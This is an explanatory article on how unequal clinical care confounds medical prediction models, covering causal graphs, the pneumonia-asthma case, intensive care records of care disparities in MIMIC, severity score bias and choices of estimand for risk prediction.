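# Unequal clinical care as a confounder in medical prediction models, and causal methods for correcting it

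## How can unequal care mislead a medical prediction model?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses known facts about a patient to estimate how likely a medical event is for that patient. The event may be a disease not yet confirmed or a future event, such as a heart attack within ten years or death before leaving hospital. Doctors use the estimates to tell patients what to expect and to decide who should get a drug, a test or a hospital bed. In the UK, for example, general practitioners use QRISK3, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, when deciding whether to prescribe preventive statins.

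Developers usually build these models from the health records of thousands of past patients. They list what staff knew about each patient at some starting moment, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and earlier diagnoses (the predictors). They then look up what happened to each patient afterwards (the outcome) and fit an equation or a machine-learning algorithm that converts the predictors into a probability of the outcome. For a new patient, the model returns roughly the rate at which the outcome occurred among similar patients in the records.

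However, the patients in the records were receiving care, and some received more than others. *Level of care* means how much testing, monitoring, nursing and treatment a patient received, whether or not anyone recorded it. It depends on how ill the patient was. It can also depend on *group membership*, meaning a characteristic such as race, sex, insurance or deprivation that people use to compare groups when judging whether a model is fair. Care changes what happens to patients and what staff write down about them, so a model fitted to the records reflects patterns of care as well as disease.

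### Reading a causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others. An arrow from smoking to lung disease means that smoking directly affects lung disease, and the absence of that arrow means that it does not. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (Mesinovic, Buhlan and Zhu, 2025) formally defines a causal graph as one in which each variable has arrows coming from all of its direct causes and no chain of arrows leads back to where it started.

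A causal diagram of unequal care needs only four variables: illness, group membership, level of care and outcome. Arrows run from illness and group membership to level of care, and from illness and level of care to outcome. Group membership has no arrow to or from illness and no direct arrow to outcome. This is a simplification, since real groups often differ in how ill they are, but it isolates the effect of unequal care.

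A *confounder* is a variable that affects two others and so creates an association between them even if neither affects the other. Illness confounds the effect of care on the outcome, because sicker patients get more care and also die more often. Simply comparing treated with untreated patients therefore makes treatment look less useful than it is, and sometimes even harmful. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from PREDICT, a cardiovascular model built on the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure tablets, the model predicts an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. Changing only the entry for tablets to "no" lowers the prediction to 8%. She should not stop taking them. The most likely explanation is that earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model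 leaves out, led doctors to prescribe the tablets and also raised her risk. *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent* (2026) reports that mechanical ventilation appears to raise hospital mortality in every intensive care database it covers, and treats this as a near-certain sign of confounders missing from the data.

A *mediator* is a variable through which one variable affects another. Level of care mediates the effect of group membership on outcome. For example, a hospital might treat one group less, causing more of that group to die. Care also mediates part of the effect of illness, since severe illness leads to treatment, which lowers the risk of death.

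In this graph, care affects only the outcome, so it is not strictly a confounder, which has to affect two variables. People still call care a confounder in a looser sense, meaning that it distorts the association a model learns between predictors and outcome, so that the association no longer reflects illness alone. Mesinovic and colleagues, for example, write of "a confounding pattern" where aggressive treatment made some pneumonia patients look safer than they were.

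### Two routes from care to error

When treatment saves patients who would otherwise have died, they are recorded as survivors, and the model learns that similar patients tend to live. Van Geloven and colleagues call the model's estimate the risk "under current care", meaning the treatment policy in force when the data were collected. Untreated risk is the probability of the outcome without the treatment in question. Where the treatment works, risk under current care is lower than untreated risk, and *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) warns that doctors who confuse the two may treat too few people. For example, QRISK3's developers studied people who were not taking statins at the start but ignored any statins they began later. A person can therefore appear to be at low risk because similar people went on to take statins.

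Kidney disease enters the record only if doctors test for it. Suppose that 10% of the people in each of two groups have the disease, and that doctors test enough to find eight in ten cases in one group but only five in ten in the other. The records will show rates of 8% and 5%, and a model fitted to them will treat the less-tested group as healthier. Too little testing therefore makes a group look safer, while too little treatment makes it look riskier. If a group gets less of both, the two errors may offset each other and leave its predicted risk close to everyone else's. Correcting for missed diagnoses requires its own methods.

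Some models predict a decision about care, such as whether to admit a patient. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 376,211 visits to the emergency department of a Boston hospital. Staff had admitted 43.4% of White patients, 28.6% of Black patients and 25.0% of Hispanic patients. The researchers trained one network with race and one without, and gave both the same vital signs, main complaint and triage score. Adding race raised the predicted chance of admission by an average of 1.9 percentage points for White patients, and lowered it by an average of 3.1 points for Black patients and 5.0 points for Hispanic patients. It hardly improved the predictions. The AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random admitted patient above a random patient who was not admitted, rose from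 0.838 to 0.839. So admission differed by race in a way that the recorded signs of illness did not explain. Staff may have treated equally ill people differently, or the groups may have differed in ways that nobody recorded. The comparison cannot separate these explanations, but in either case a hospital that used the network with race to help decide who needs a bed would perpetuate the difference.

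### A worked example

In a hypothetical hospital, patients have a disease with a mild and a severe form. Without treatment, 40% of severe patients and 15% of mild patients die. Treatment cuts these rates to 8% and 3%. Doctors treat 90% of severe patients in group A but only 50% in group B. They treat 10% of mild patients in both groups.

A model that knows severity and group, and has plenty of data, will learn the death rate in each cell. By the graph, that rate is an average over treated and untreated patients:

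P(death | illness, group) = Σ P(care | illness, group) × P(death | illness, care)

With only two levels of care, the learned risk equals the untreated risk minus the share of patients treated times the benefit of treatment. For severe patients in group A, that is 40 − 0.9 × 32, or 11.2%.

| Patients | Untreated risk | Risk if treated | Share treated | Risk the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
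| Mild, either group | 15% | 3% | 10% | 13.8% |
| Severe, group A | 40% | 8% | 90% | 11.2% |
| Severe, group B | 40% | 8% | 50% | 24.0% |
| Severe, model blind to group | 40% | 8% | 70% | 17.6% |

The last row assumes equal numbers of severe patients in the two groups.

The first three figures are exactly right as forecasts of what will happen if the hospital carries on as before. Among severe patients in group A, 11.2% did die. Ordinary testing does not expose the problem because developers normally check a model on patients held back from the same records, and those patients had the same doctors.

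None of these figures is a reliable guide to who needs treatment. The 13.8% for mild patients comes closest to their untreated risk, only 1.2 points below it, because so few of them were treated. But it is higher than the 11.2% for severe patients in group A, who look safe because nearly all of them received treatment that worked. Without treatment, these severe patients would die nearly three times as often as mild patients. Treatment lowers their risk of death by 32 percentage points, compared with 12 for mild patients. The order reverses when doctors treat more than about 82% of severe patients. Below that share, severe patients correctly appear to be at higher risk than mild patients, but the gap is too small.

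If the hospital adopted the model and treated everyone whose predicted risk is above 12%, it would treat all the mild patients in group A and none of the severe ones. Among 1,000 mild and 1,000 severe patients in that group, the old practice would result in 138 mild and 112 severe deaths, 250 in all. The new rule would result in 30 mild and 400 severe deaths, 430 in all.

The 24% for severe patients in group B understates their untreated risk by 16 points. It also makes them look more than twice as sick as severe patients in group A, although the two are equally sick. The entire 12.8-point difference arises because group membership affects the care patients receive. A hospital that treated only patients with a predicted risk above 20% would reverse the inequality. It would treat severe patients in group B and withdraw treatment from those in group A, whose death rate would rise from 11.2%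 to 40%.

A model that ignores group membership predicts a 17.6% risk of death for every severe patient. Under current care, this is too low for group B and too high for group A, and it is less than half the untreated risk in both. An auditor who checked *calibration*, the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which outcomes occur, would find 36% more deaths among severe patients in group B than the model predicted. The auditor might well recommend adding group membership as a predictor. That would fix the calibration, but the new predictions, 11.2% for group A and 24% for group B, would be worse guides to treatment than 17.6% because they differ for patients who are equally ill.

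In this hospital, the developers could avoid this problem by fitting the model to untreated patients only, because the model includes severity and nothing else except group influenced the doctors. If severity were missing from the records, this method would make group B look sicker, although the groups are equally ill. With equal numbers of mild and severe patients in each group, severe cases make up 10% of the untreated patients in group A and 36% of those in group B. Level of care is a *collider*, a variable that two others both affect, and selecting patients by a collider creates an association between its causes. Van Geloven and colleagues found that this kind of selection is common in practice. They cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on heart-lung machines. All 58 used only patients who had received the therapy, and 11 of them said that their main aim was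 to help decide who should start it.

### The pneumonia model and asthma

The best-known real case comes from a 1990s project on the cost of medical care, in which researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University looked for pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight ways of predicting death, from logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted predictors, to neural networks. The data covered 14,199 adults from 78 US hospitals, about 11% of whom died. The models did well on patients held back from training. When each model predicted survival for about 30% of patients, fewer than 1.5% of those patients died.

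Every patient in the database had been in hospital, though. To apply the predictions to home treatment, the researchers had to assume that patients with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They stated this assumption, as did Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, a paper from the same project. A trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital would have removed the need for the assumption, but Cooper and colleagues ruled it out as unethical because some severely ill people would have been sent home.

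The assumption failed for patients with asthma. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one of the project's methods produced readable if-then rules. One rule gave pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death than other patients. The pattern in the data was real. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually admitted these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Asthma patients were in the same position as the severe patients in group A above. A system that sent low-risk patients home would have denied them the intensive care that lowered their risk.

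Because of this discovery, the team chose to try logistic regression on patients instead of neural networks, even though the networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, they had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But if the rules had picked up the asthma pattern, the networks surely had too, and nobody could read a network to find other misleading patterns. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get aggressive treatment and so look safe. Logistic regression had learned the same asthma pattern, but the team could see its weight and change it by hand.

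The intensive care explanation is plausible, but it cannot be confirmed from the study's data because the 46 variables include neither treatments nor admission to intensive care. Other sources give it some support. Lythgoe (2025), in *The use of machine learning based models to predict the severity*, notes that patients with severe pneumonia do better if they reach intensive care earlier than others who are just as ill. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) suggests that people with asthma may also get care sooner. However, *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* examined people with severe sepsis, all of them in intensive care, and found that 21.6% of the 125 with stable asthma died within 28 days, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. Something other than admission to intensive care may therefore contribute to the lower death rate. This comparison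 is only a reason for caution, because it does not adjust for age or other illness and concerns sepsis rather than pneumonia.

*The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* offers better evidence that treatment shaped the pneumonia records. It uses the same database to plot the risk of death against blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. Without treatment, risk should rise smoothly with the level. The fitted curve instead has jumps and reversals, which suggests that doctors changed the treatment at particular levels. This evidence is indirect, but it doesn't require records of which treatment each patient received.

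Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted the pneumonia data with a type of model that has a separate risk curve for each predictor, so that a doctor can inspect them one at a time. Asthma again appeared to protect patients. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain did too, which the original team had not noticed, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received early or aggressive care. The model also predicted a lower risk for patients with no blood urea nitrogen result, presumably because doctors do not order the test for people who look healthy. The age curve had a small jump at about 86. Caruana and colleagues wondered whether doctors treat the very old differently, but they allowed that the jump might be an artefact.

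Similar findings still appear. *Risk Stratification for In-Hospital Mortality in Alzheimer's Disease Using Interpretable Regression* reports that admission to intensive care, anaemia and difficulty swallowing are each associated with lower odds of death among hospital patients with Alzheimer's disease. The authors attribute this to the attention such patients receive, but again they did not test this directly.

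Caruana and colleagues propose correcting a readable model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. But the database doesn't show how patients with asthma and pneumonia fare at home, so an expert has to guess how large the correction should be. Better data can help. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, used data from a study of 2,287 patients that included people treated at home. They also widened the outcome from death to include severe complications and admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. A patient whom intensive care rescued from one of these therefore no longer counted as a good result. However, doctors had still chosen who went home, so illness confounded any comparison of home with hospital.

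Whether the asthma term needs repair depends on how the model will be used. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) says the unrepaired pneumonia model is good for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen under the care patients actually get, but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. A hospital can easily move from one use to the other. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* describes a hospital mortality model that its developers meant for early conversations about goals of care and palliative care. While the team was planning how staff would work with it, someone asked whether it could also be used to triage patients.

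## How unequal is care between equally ill patients, and can records show it?

The unequal treatment was easy to see in the worked example because we knew who was severely ill. Real records have no such label, so to find out whether care is unequal, researchers have to work out from the records how ill each patient was and how much care each received.

Much of this research concerns intensive care, where staff record a great deal, and much of it uses data from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The hospital has released its intensive care records to researchers as the databases MIMIC-III, which covers 2001 to 2012, and MIMIC-IV, which covers 2008 to 2019.

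### Measuring care and illness

Researchers measure the level of care by counting what staff recorded, such as nursing tasks, blood tests, readings of vital signs and hours on a ventilator. Counts of blood tests are more reliable than counts of nursing tasks. A laboratory returns a result for almost every test it runs, so a missing result usually means that nobody did the test, whereas a nurse can turn a patient in bed and forget to record it.

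Illness is harder to measure. Most studies use a severity score, which combines a patient's measurements into one number, and treat patients with the same score as equally ill. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* (Sarkar, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes three common scores. APACHE IVa uses 142 variables and takes the worst values from the patient's first 24 hours in intensive care. OASIS uses ten variables from the same period. SOFA gives points for poor function in each of six organ systems.

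However, care affects the scores. Frequent testing gives a patient more chances to produce an extreme value, while early treatment may prevent one. SOFA gives points for drugs that raise blood pressure, so a doctor's decision to treat can raise a patient's score. The scores also leave out frailty and other things that staff can see at the bedside. If one group is frailer and gets more care for that reason, an analysis that adjusts only for the score will attribute the extra care to group membership.

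### Turning and mouth care

Researchers can rely less on severity scores by studying care that every patient should get equally often. For example, nurses reposition ventilated patients to prevent pressure ulcers and clean their mouths to prevent infection. Hospitals set a protocol for both tasks, so a patient who gets less than the protocol requires has probably received too little care, however ill they are.

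Weishaupt, Wang and colleagues, in *Care Phenotypes In Critical Care*, applied this idea to 8,919 ventilated patients in MIMIC-IV. The protocol called for turning patients every two hours. For each day, the researchers divided 24 hours by the number of charted turns to get the average interval between turns. They excluded the days on which ventilation began and ended because those days were incomplete. Angelotti, Gallifant and colleagues had earlier compared the same patients' charted turns with a simulation of the protocol and found that staff often departed from it (conference abstract, *43rd International Symposium on Intensive Care & Emergency Medicine*, 2024).

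Heavier patients went longer between turns than "equivalently sick peers". The researchers ranked patients by weight and by turning interval, and each additional percentile of weight went with a 0.076 percentile increase in interval. A patient at the 90th percentile of weight would therefore rank only about six percentiles higher for turning interval than a patient at the 10th. In the conference analysis, weight explained at most about 2% of the variation in turning.

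Patients who went longer between turns also went longer between mouth care. Each additional percentile of turning interval was associated with about a fifth of a percentile more in mouth-care interval, nearly three times as steep as the link with weight. This suggests that some patients miss out on several kinds of basic care. Weishaupt and colleagues want to identify such patients directly and group them into "care phenotypes" based on the care they received, instead of relying on labels such as race.

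The data can't show why heavier patients had fewer charted turns. Prejudice is one possibility, but turning a heavy patient also takes more effort. *Design and Development of Smart Weight Measurement, Lateral Turning and Transfer Bedding* notes that turning patients by hand can injure staff. Nurses may also skip a turn when moving the patient would be dangerous, so even a protocol does not entirely remove the influence of illness on turning. The study also counts chart entries, so a busy nurse who turned a patient and cleaned the patient's mouth but recorded neither would create the same link between the two tasks.

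Charts can also make care look better than it was. In *Pilot study*, a test of sensors that track patients' positions, the system did not count one turn of a very heavy patient who had sunk back into the pillows. A nurse could reasonably have charted that turn. If this happens often, heavier patients are at a greater disadvantage than the charts suggest.

### Lactate tests and vital signs

Blood tests leave a more reliable record, but no protocol sets how often every patient should have them. Pradhan, Haug and colleagues (2025), in *Potential source of bias in AI models*, studied lactate tests in 15,601 MIMIC-IV patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Lactate is one of the two main signs doctors use to diagnose septic shock. The researchers examined who was tested on the first day and how often those patients were tested again.

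They drew a causal graph to choose twelve variables to adjust for, including age, other illnesses, the source of infection, the SOFA score and the volume of fluids given. For the first question, they used targeted maximum likelihood estimation. This method fits one model of the outcome (here, testing) and another of group membership, then uses the second to correct the first. In a large sample, the estimate will be close to the truth if the data include every variable that needs adjustment and at least one of the two models is right.

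Pradhan and colleagues found that Black patients were slightly more likely than White patients to have a lactate test on the first day. Their odds were 1.19 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.34). If half of White patients had a test, about 54% of Black patients would have one. The study found no clear difference for Asian or Hispanic patients, for women or for people with limited English.

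The number of tests over the whole stay did not clearly differ by race or language either. Women had 6% fewer tests than men. Privately insured patients had 7% more than others, and patients with planned admissions had 70% more. Pradhan and colleagues caution that the differences between groups may be too small to matter clinically.

The result for Black patients does not necessarily mean that they received better care than equally ill White patients. Non-White and White patients had the same median SOFA score, 6, but non-White patients had a higher median lactate level, 2.5 against 2.2 millimoles per litre. They may have been sicker in ways that the SOFA score does not measure, in which case more testing was appropriate. Giving fluids is also part of care, so adjusting for fluids can hide some of the inequality if doctors give one group less fluid and also test it less.

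Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data*, looked at a much wider range of measurements. For 23,426 patients from MIMIC-III, they counted readings of 11 vital signs and 35 laboratory tests, as well as the hours in which a vital sign had no reading. They used the same estimation method as Pradhan and colleagues and adjusted for demographic characteristics and two severity scores, SOFA and SAPS II.

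In the first 24 hours, Black patients had fewer recorded vital signs than White patients:

| Average number in the first 24 hours, after adjustment | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure readings | 34.2 | 32.8 |
| Blood oxygen readings | 30.6 | 28.8 |
| Temperature readings | 11.7 | 9.7 |
| Haematocrit tests | 2.75 | 2.49 |

The gap was largest for temperature, at about 18%, and only 4% for blood pressure. Hispanic patients also had fewer blood pressure readings than White patients, 32.4 on average. Laboratory tests showed no consistent pattern by race, except for haematocrit, the share of red cells in the blood. Insurance and language made no consistent difference either. Men had about one more temperature reading than women.

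Patients aged 65 or over had more temperature readings than those aged 18 to 30 (12.2 compared with 9.7), but fewer laboratory tests. The number of measurements of one kind is therefore a poor guide to a patient's overall level of care.

Shi and colleagues also predicted death within the next 12 hours from the measurement patterns alone. The model had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.85 for a model that used the measured values. Staff evidently measure some patients more because they are worried about them, which makes measurement patterns hard to interpret as evidence of unfair care. If the severity scores don't capture everything that worries staff, some of the difference between groups may reflect unrecorded illness.

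Bedside monitors can measure blood pressure and blood oxygen continuously, but MIMIC-III contains the readings that nurses verified, roughly once an hour. Fewer readings may therefore reflect less record-keeping rather than less monitoring. The study also included only patients with an arterial line, a tube in an artery that tracks blood pressure. Doctors decide who gets one, so the researchers selected patients by level of care, which is a collider. This selection alone could make the groups differ in illness.

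### When the severity score is wrong for one group

The most serious objection to these comparisons is that severity scores do not work equally well for every group. Sarkar and colleagues tested the scores on 166,751 patients from MIMIC-III and eICU, which covers 208 US hospitals. They calculated the observed-to-expected ratio, which is the number of deaths divided by the number the score predicted. A ratio below 1 means the score predicted too many deaths.

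| Group | APACHE IVa in eICU | OASIS in MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| White | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Hispanic | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Black | 0.67 | 0.68 |

APACHE IVa and SOFA both overpredicted death in every group, but most of all for Black and Hispanic patients. If APACHE IVa predicted 120 deaths among 1,000 White patients and 120 among 1,000 Black patients, about 91 White and 80 Black patients would die at the observed ratios of actual to predicted deaths. SOFA showed a similar pattern, although its errors differed less between groups among the sickest patients. The AUROC hardly revealed the problem because it measures only how well a score ranks patients. For APACHE IVa, it was between 0.86 and 0.89 in all four groups.

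An error like this can make equal care look unequal. Suppose that nurses take 12 temperature readings a day from severely ill patients and 8 from moderately ill patients, regardless of race. Suppose also that a severity score is right for every White patient, but a quarter of the Black patients it rates as severely ill are only moderately ill. Among patients rated severely ill, White patients will average 12 readings a day and Black patients 11, even though the nurses treated equally ill patients the same.

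The opposite error can hide a real disparity. If a quarter of the White patients rated severe are only moderately ill, White patients with that rating will average 11 readings. If nurses take only 11 readings from severely ill Black patients, the two groups will appear to be monitored equally.

If SOFA and SAPS II overstate how ill Black patients are, the vital-sign gap that Shi and colleagues found could be partly or wholly an artefact. The same error would make the true difference in lactate testing larger than the estimate, because Black patients would be less ill than White patients with the same score and would still have more tests. But the higher lactate levels of non-White patients suggest that SOFA may have understated their illness. Nobody can correct the estimates with confidence without knowing which way the score errs in the population studied.

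Sarkar and colleagues suggest that SOFA might overstate some patients' illness because it assumes that everyone starts from the same healthy baseline. Someone with chronic kidney disease may have high creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, even when well, and so get points without having deteriorated. They add that scores may also overstate illness in people with obesity, which could affect the finding about weight and turning. That finding is less vulnerable to this problem than the others, though, because the turning protocol does not depend on a patient's score.

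Low ratios do not prove that the scores overstate illness, because care affects deaths too. If Black patients had received better treatment than White patients with the same score, fewer would have died than predicted, as happened with the asthma patients in the pneumonia data. Sarkar and colleagues consider this unlikely, given other research on how hospitals treat Black and Hispanic patients. But using the scores to measure unequal care would then be circular, because checking the scores against deaths already requires an assumption about care.

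Intensive care databases also contain only the patients hospitals admitted to intensive care. *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (2025) found that minority patients in Australia and the United States entered intensive care younger and sicker than majority patients. By contrast, *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (2025) found similar illness severity before intensive care across racial groups in MIMIC-IV and eICU, but one of its severity measures was a version of OASIS.

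### Comparing patients by their response to treatment

Another approach, called principal fairness, is to ask whether patients who would respond to treatment in the same way are equally likely to get it. *Causal Fairness Assessment of Treatment Allocation with Electronic Health Records* (Zhang, Richter and colleagues, 2022) used it to study 21,213 patients with narrowed heart arteries at a New York hospital. Doctors gave 29% of them bypass surgery, which routes blood around a blockage. The rest had a less invasive procedure that opens the artery from inside, usually with a stent.

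The researchers divided patients by whether they would have a heart attack within a year if they had surgery, and whether they would if they had stenting. This gives four types: those who would avoid a heart attack with either procedure, only with surgery, only with stenting, or with neither. Treatment satisfies principal fairness if, within each type, the probability of surgery does not depend on group membership.

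Nobody can observe a patient's type, because each patient gets only one of the procedures. Zhang and colleagues instead estimated each patient's risk of a heart attack after each procedure. Suppose a patient's risk is 20% after surgery and 40% after stenting. If the two outcomes are independent for patients with the same recorded characteristics, the probability that only surgery would prevent a heart attack is 0.8 × 0.4, or 32%, and the probability that neither procedure would is 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%.

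The method then averages the chance of surgery across all patients in a group, giving more weight to those who are more likely to be of the type in question:

P(surgery | type, group) = Σ P(surgery | x, group) × P(type | x, group) × P(x | group) ÷ Σ P(type | x, group) × P(x | group)

Here x stands for a patient's recorded characteristics, and both sums run over all their possible values. The estimated probabilities of surgery were:

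| Procedure that would avoid a heart attack | Men | Women | Other patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 29.6% | 25.2% | 28.9% | 23.5% |
| Only surgery | 24.5% | 16.8% | 22.7% | 15.4% |
| Only stenting | 26.5% | 28.1% | 27.2% | 26.0% |
| Neither | 34.0% | 32.7% | 35.3% | 26.6% |

The gaps that matter most for health are among patients who need surgery to avoid a heart attack. Of these patients, women were 7.7 percentage points less likely than men to get surgery (confidence interval 4.2 to 11.2 points), and Black patients were 7.2 points less likely than others. The largest racial gap, 8.7 points, was among patients for whom neither procedure would prevent a heart attack, though more surgery might have helped them in other ways, such as relieving chest pain.

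These results need caution because the independence assumption is impossible to test and may well be wrong. A patient frail enough to do badly after one procedure may also do badly after the other. In simulated data, Zhang and colleagues' method recovered the unfairness they had built in, but they had generated the two outcomes independently, so the simulation did not test this assumption.

The method also requires the records to include every confounder of treatment and outcome. The researchers used demographic details, diagnoses, medications, insurance and neighbourhood deprivation, but not images showing which arteries were blocked. Doctors rely heavily on these images when choosing between surgery and stenting. If women more often have blockages that suit a stent, part of the gap may be clinically justified. Leaving out insurance and deprivation barely changed the estimates, but leaving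 out the images could still have biased them. Race was also missing for about half of the patients in the hospital's full database, and the researchers excluded patients without it.

Surprisingly, the largest of the four types in every group was patients who would have a heart attack whichever procedure they had, so this type included at least a quarter of patients. Some of the recorded heart attacks may have been the ones that led to the procedure. If so, the types do not describe how patients respond to treatment.

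Even if all the assumptions hold, principal fairness does not show that doctors discriminated. Zhang and colleagues point out that doctors cannot know a patient's type when they choose a treatment. They present the measure as a way to judge the system's results, which also depend on patients' preferences and hospital capacity.

### Looking for the reasons

An early attempt to explain differences in care examined mistrust between patients and staff. In *Modeling Mistrust in End-of-Life Care*, Boag, Suresh and colleagues (2018) searched the notes from 48,273 admissions in MIMIC-III for patients whom staff had described as noncompliant, and found 464. They then trained a model to predict this label from 620 charted details, such as agitation, pain and family meetings, and used the predicted probability as each patient's mistrust score.

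Among patients near the end of life, the median Black patient spent 550 minutes longer on a ventilator than the median White patient. The difference between patients with high and low mistrust scores was 2,150 minutes, and Black patients tended to have higher scores. Boag and colleagues suggest that patients who distrust their doctors may be less willing to give up aggressive treatment for comfort care. If so, the group that received more treatment was not necessarily better off, since prolonged ventilation can make a patient's last days more painful without improving the outcome.

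The mistrust score correlated only weakly with two severity scores, OASIS (0.095) and SAPS II (0.045), which the researchers took as evidence that they had not simply measured illness. But agitation was one of the strongest predictors of a high mistrust score, and it is also a common effect of critical illness and ventilation. Long ventilation may therefore have raised the score, rather than mistrust prolonging the ventilation. The noncompliance label is also doubtful. Boag and colleagues acknowledge that staff may call patients noncompliant when they simply cannot get their medicines, and the label may reflect the staff's attitude as much as the patient's.

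*Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference* (2024) uses sepsis records from 12 New England hospitals to try to infer clinicians' goals from their decisions, and looks for differences by sex and ethnicity. It cites earlier findings that men receive more nursing per admission and that severely ill women are less likely than men to receive life support such as ventilation. Inferring goals depends on knowing what clinicians knew about each patient, so unrecorded illness can bias this method's results too.

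Some reasons for unequal care are unlikely to appear in a chart. In interviews for *Factors Contributing to Discriminatory Nursing Care*, nurses said that wealthy or well-known patients got their medicines and saw a doctor sooner, and that staff visited prisoners and people with addictions less often. These accounts show how unequal care can arise, but not how common it is or how much it contributed to the differences in the Boston records.

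Data from a single hospital also can't show inequality between hospitals. *Alternative Approaches to Characterizing Disparate Care by Race, Ethnicity, and Insurance* reports that hospitals treating a disproportionate share of Black patients tend to have less funding and lower quality, and often have worse outcomes for both Black and White patients. Black patients would therefore receive worse care on average even if every hospital treated its own patients equally, and a model trained on records from many hospitals could learn that difference.

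## Which risk should a model predict when patients were cared for differently?

In the hypothetical hospital, the model predicts a 24% risk of death for severe patients in group B. This is correct under current care, but their risk would be 40% without treatment and 11.2% if doctors treated them as they treat group A. A correction should therefore raise the prediction if the model is meant to estimate untreated risk, and lower it if the model is meant to estimate risk under group A's care. Nobody can judge a correction until the developers have stated the *estimand*, the exact quantity they want the model to estimate.

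### Three risks for the same patient

Besides risk under current care and untreated risk, developers can aim for *equal-care risk*, the probability of the outcome if the patient gets the level of care that equally ill patients in a stated reference group get. With group A as the reference, it is:

Equal-care risk = Σ P(care | illness, group A) × P(death | illness, care)

The sum runs over the levels of care. For severe patients, it comes to 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 40, or 11.2%.

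| Severe patients | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under current care | 11.2% | 24.0% |
| Untreated risk | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Equal-care risk (reference: group A) | 11.2% | 11.2% |

Untreated risk and equal-care risk both remove the gap between the groups, but only untreated risk is safe to use for deciding treatment. Equal-care risk removes the effect of group membership on care but not the effect of illness. Severe patients therefore still appear to be at lower risk than mild patients, whose equal-care risk is 13.8%.

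The equal-care risk also depends on which group is the reference. With group B as the reference, every severe patient would have an equal-care risk of 24%. Group A is the natural choice here because the treatment works and group A gets more of it. The choice is harder when more care may not be better, as with long ventilation near the end of life.

The reference can also be a standard of care that no group receives. In *Predictably unequal*, Paulus and Kent (2020) argue that models should predict death under ideal care when they help doctors decide whether further intensive care would be futile. A model trained on actual deaths may assign a higher risk to the kinds of patients who go to hospitals with poorer care. Doctors may then withdraw treatment from similar patients earlier, and those patients' deaths will appear to confirm the prediction.

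### Four ways to handle treatment

Many treatments start after the moment of prediction, so a developer has to decide how to handle patients who later received one. Van Geloven and colleagues (2020) describe four strategies, which they adapted from European guidance on clinical trials. In the formulas below, T is the time until the outcome, V is the time until treatment starts, t is the end of the prediction period and x is what doctors know about the patient at the start. The last two columns apply each strategy to severe patients in the hypothetical hospital, assuming that doctors decide on treatment before anyone dies.

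| Strategy | Estimand | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore treatment | Risk of the outcome, treated or not | P(T ≤ t given x) | 11.2% | 24% |
| Composite | Risk of the outcome or treatment, whichever comes first | P(min(T, V) ≤ t given x) | 94% | 70% |
| While untreated | Risk of the outcome before any treatment | P(T ≤ t and T < V given x) | 4% | 20% |
| Hypothetical | Risk of the outcome if treatment never started | P(T ≤ t given x, with V set to infinity) | 40% | 40% |

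A model that ignores treatment predicts risk under current care, and one that uses the hypothetical strategy predicts risk without treatment. The patients are the same under every strategy, but group B appears sicker than group A under two strategies, healthier under the composite strategy, and equally sick under the hypothetical strategy.

Van Geloven and colleagues illustrated the strategies with 2,045 Dutch patients who were starting dialysis. The outcome was death within ten years and the treatment was a kidney transplant. For a 50-year-old on haemodialysis, the risk of death was 43% with transplants as available at the time, and 59% to 62% without any transplants, depending on the method of estimation. The risk of dying before getting a transplant was 34%, and the composite risk of death or transplant was 95%. The models used only age and type of dialysis, so these figures are not suitable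 for advising patients.

Someone deciding whether to start a treatment needs to know the untreated risk. The other three risks depend on how often doctors treated similar patients in the past, so they become inaccurate as soon as doctors start treating differently, which a model for treatment decisions is meant to bring about. A doctor also needs to know the risk with treatment, since a patient at high untreated risk may gain little from treatment.

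Risk under current care suits a patient who wants to know what to expect. The composite is often more useful for planning capacity. A health service that knows 5% of new patients will be alive without a transplant in ten years can estimate how many dialysis places those patients will need. The while-untreated risk is useful when a treatment is in short supply. A transplant service can use it to estimate how many people will die while waiting for a liver. All these forecasts assume that treatment policy stays the same.

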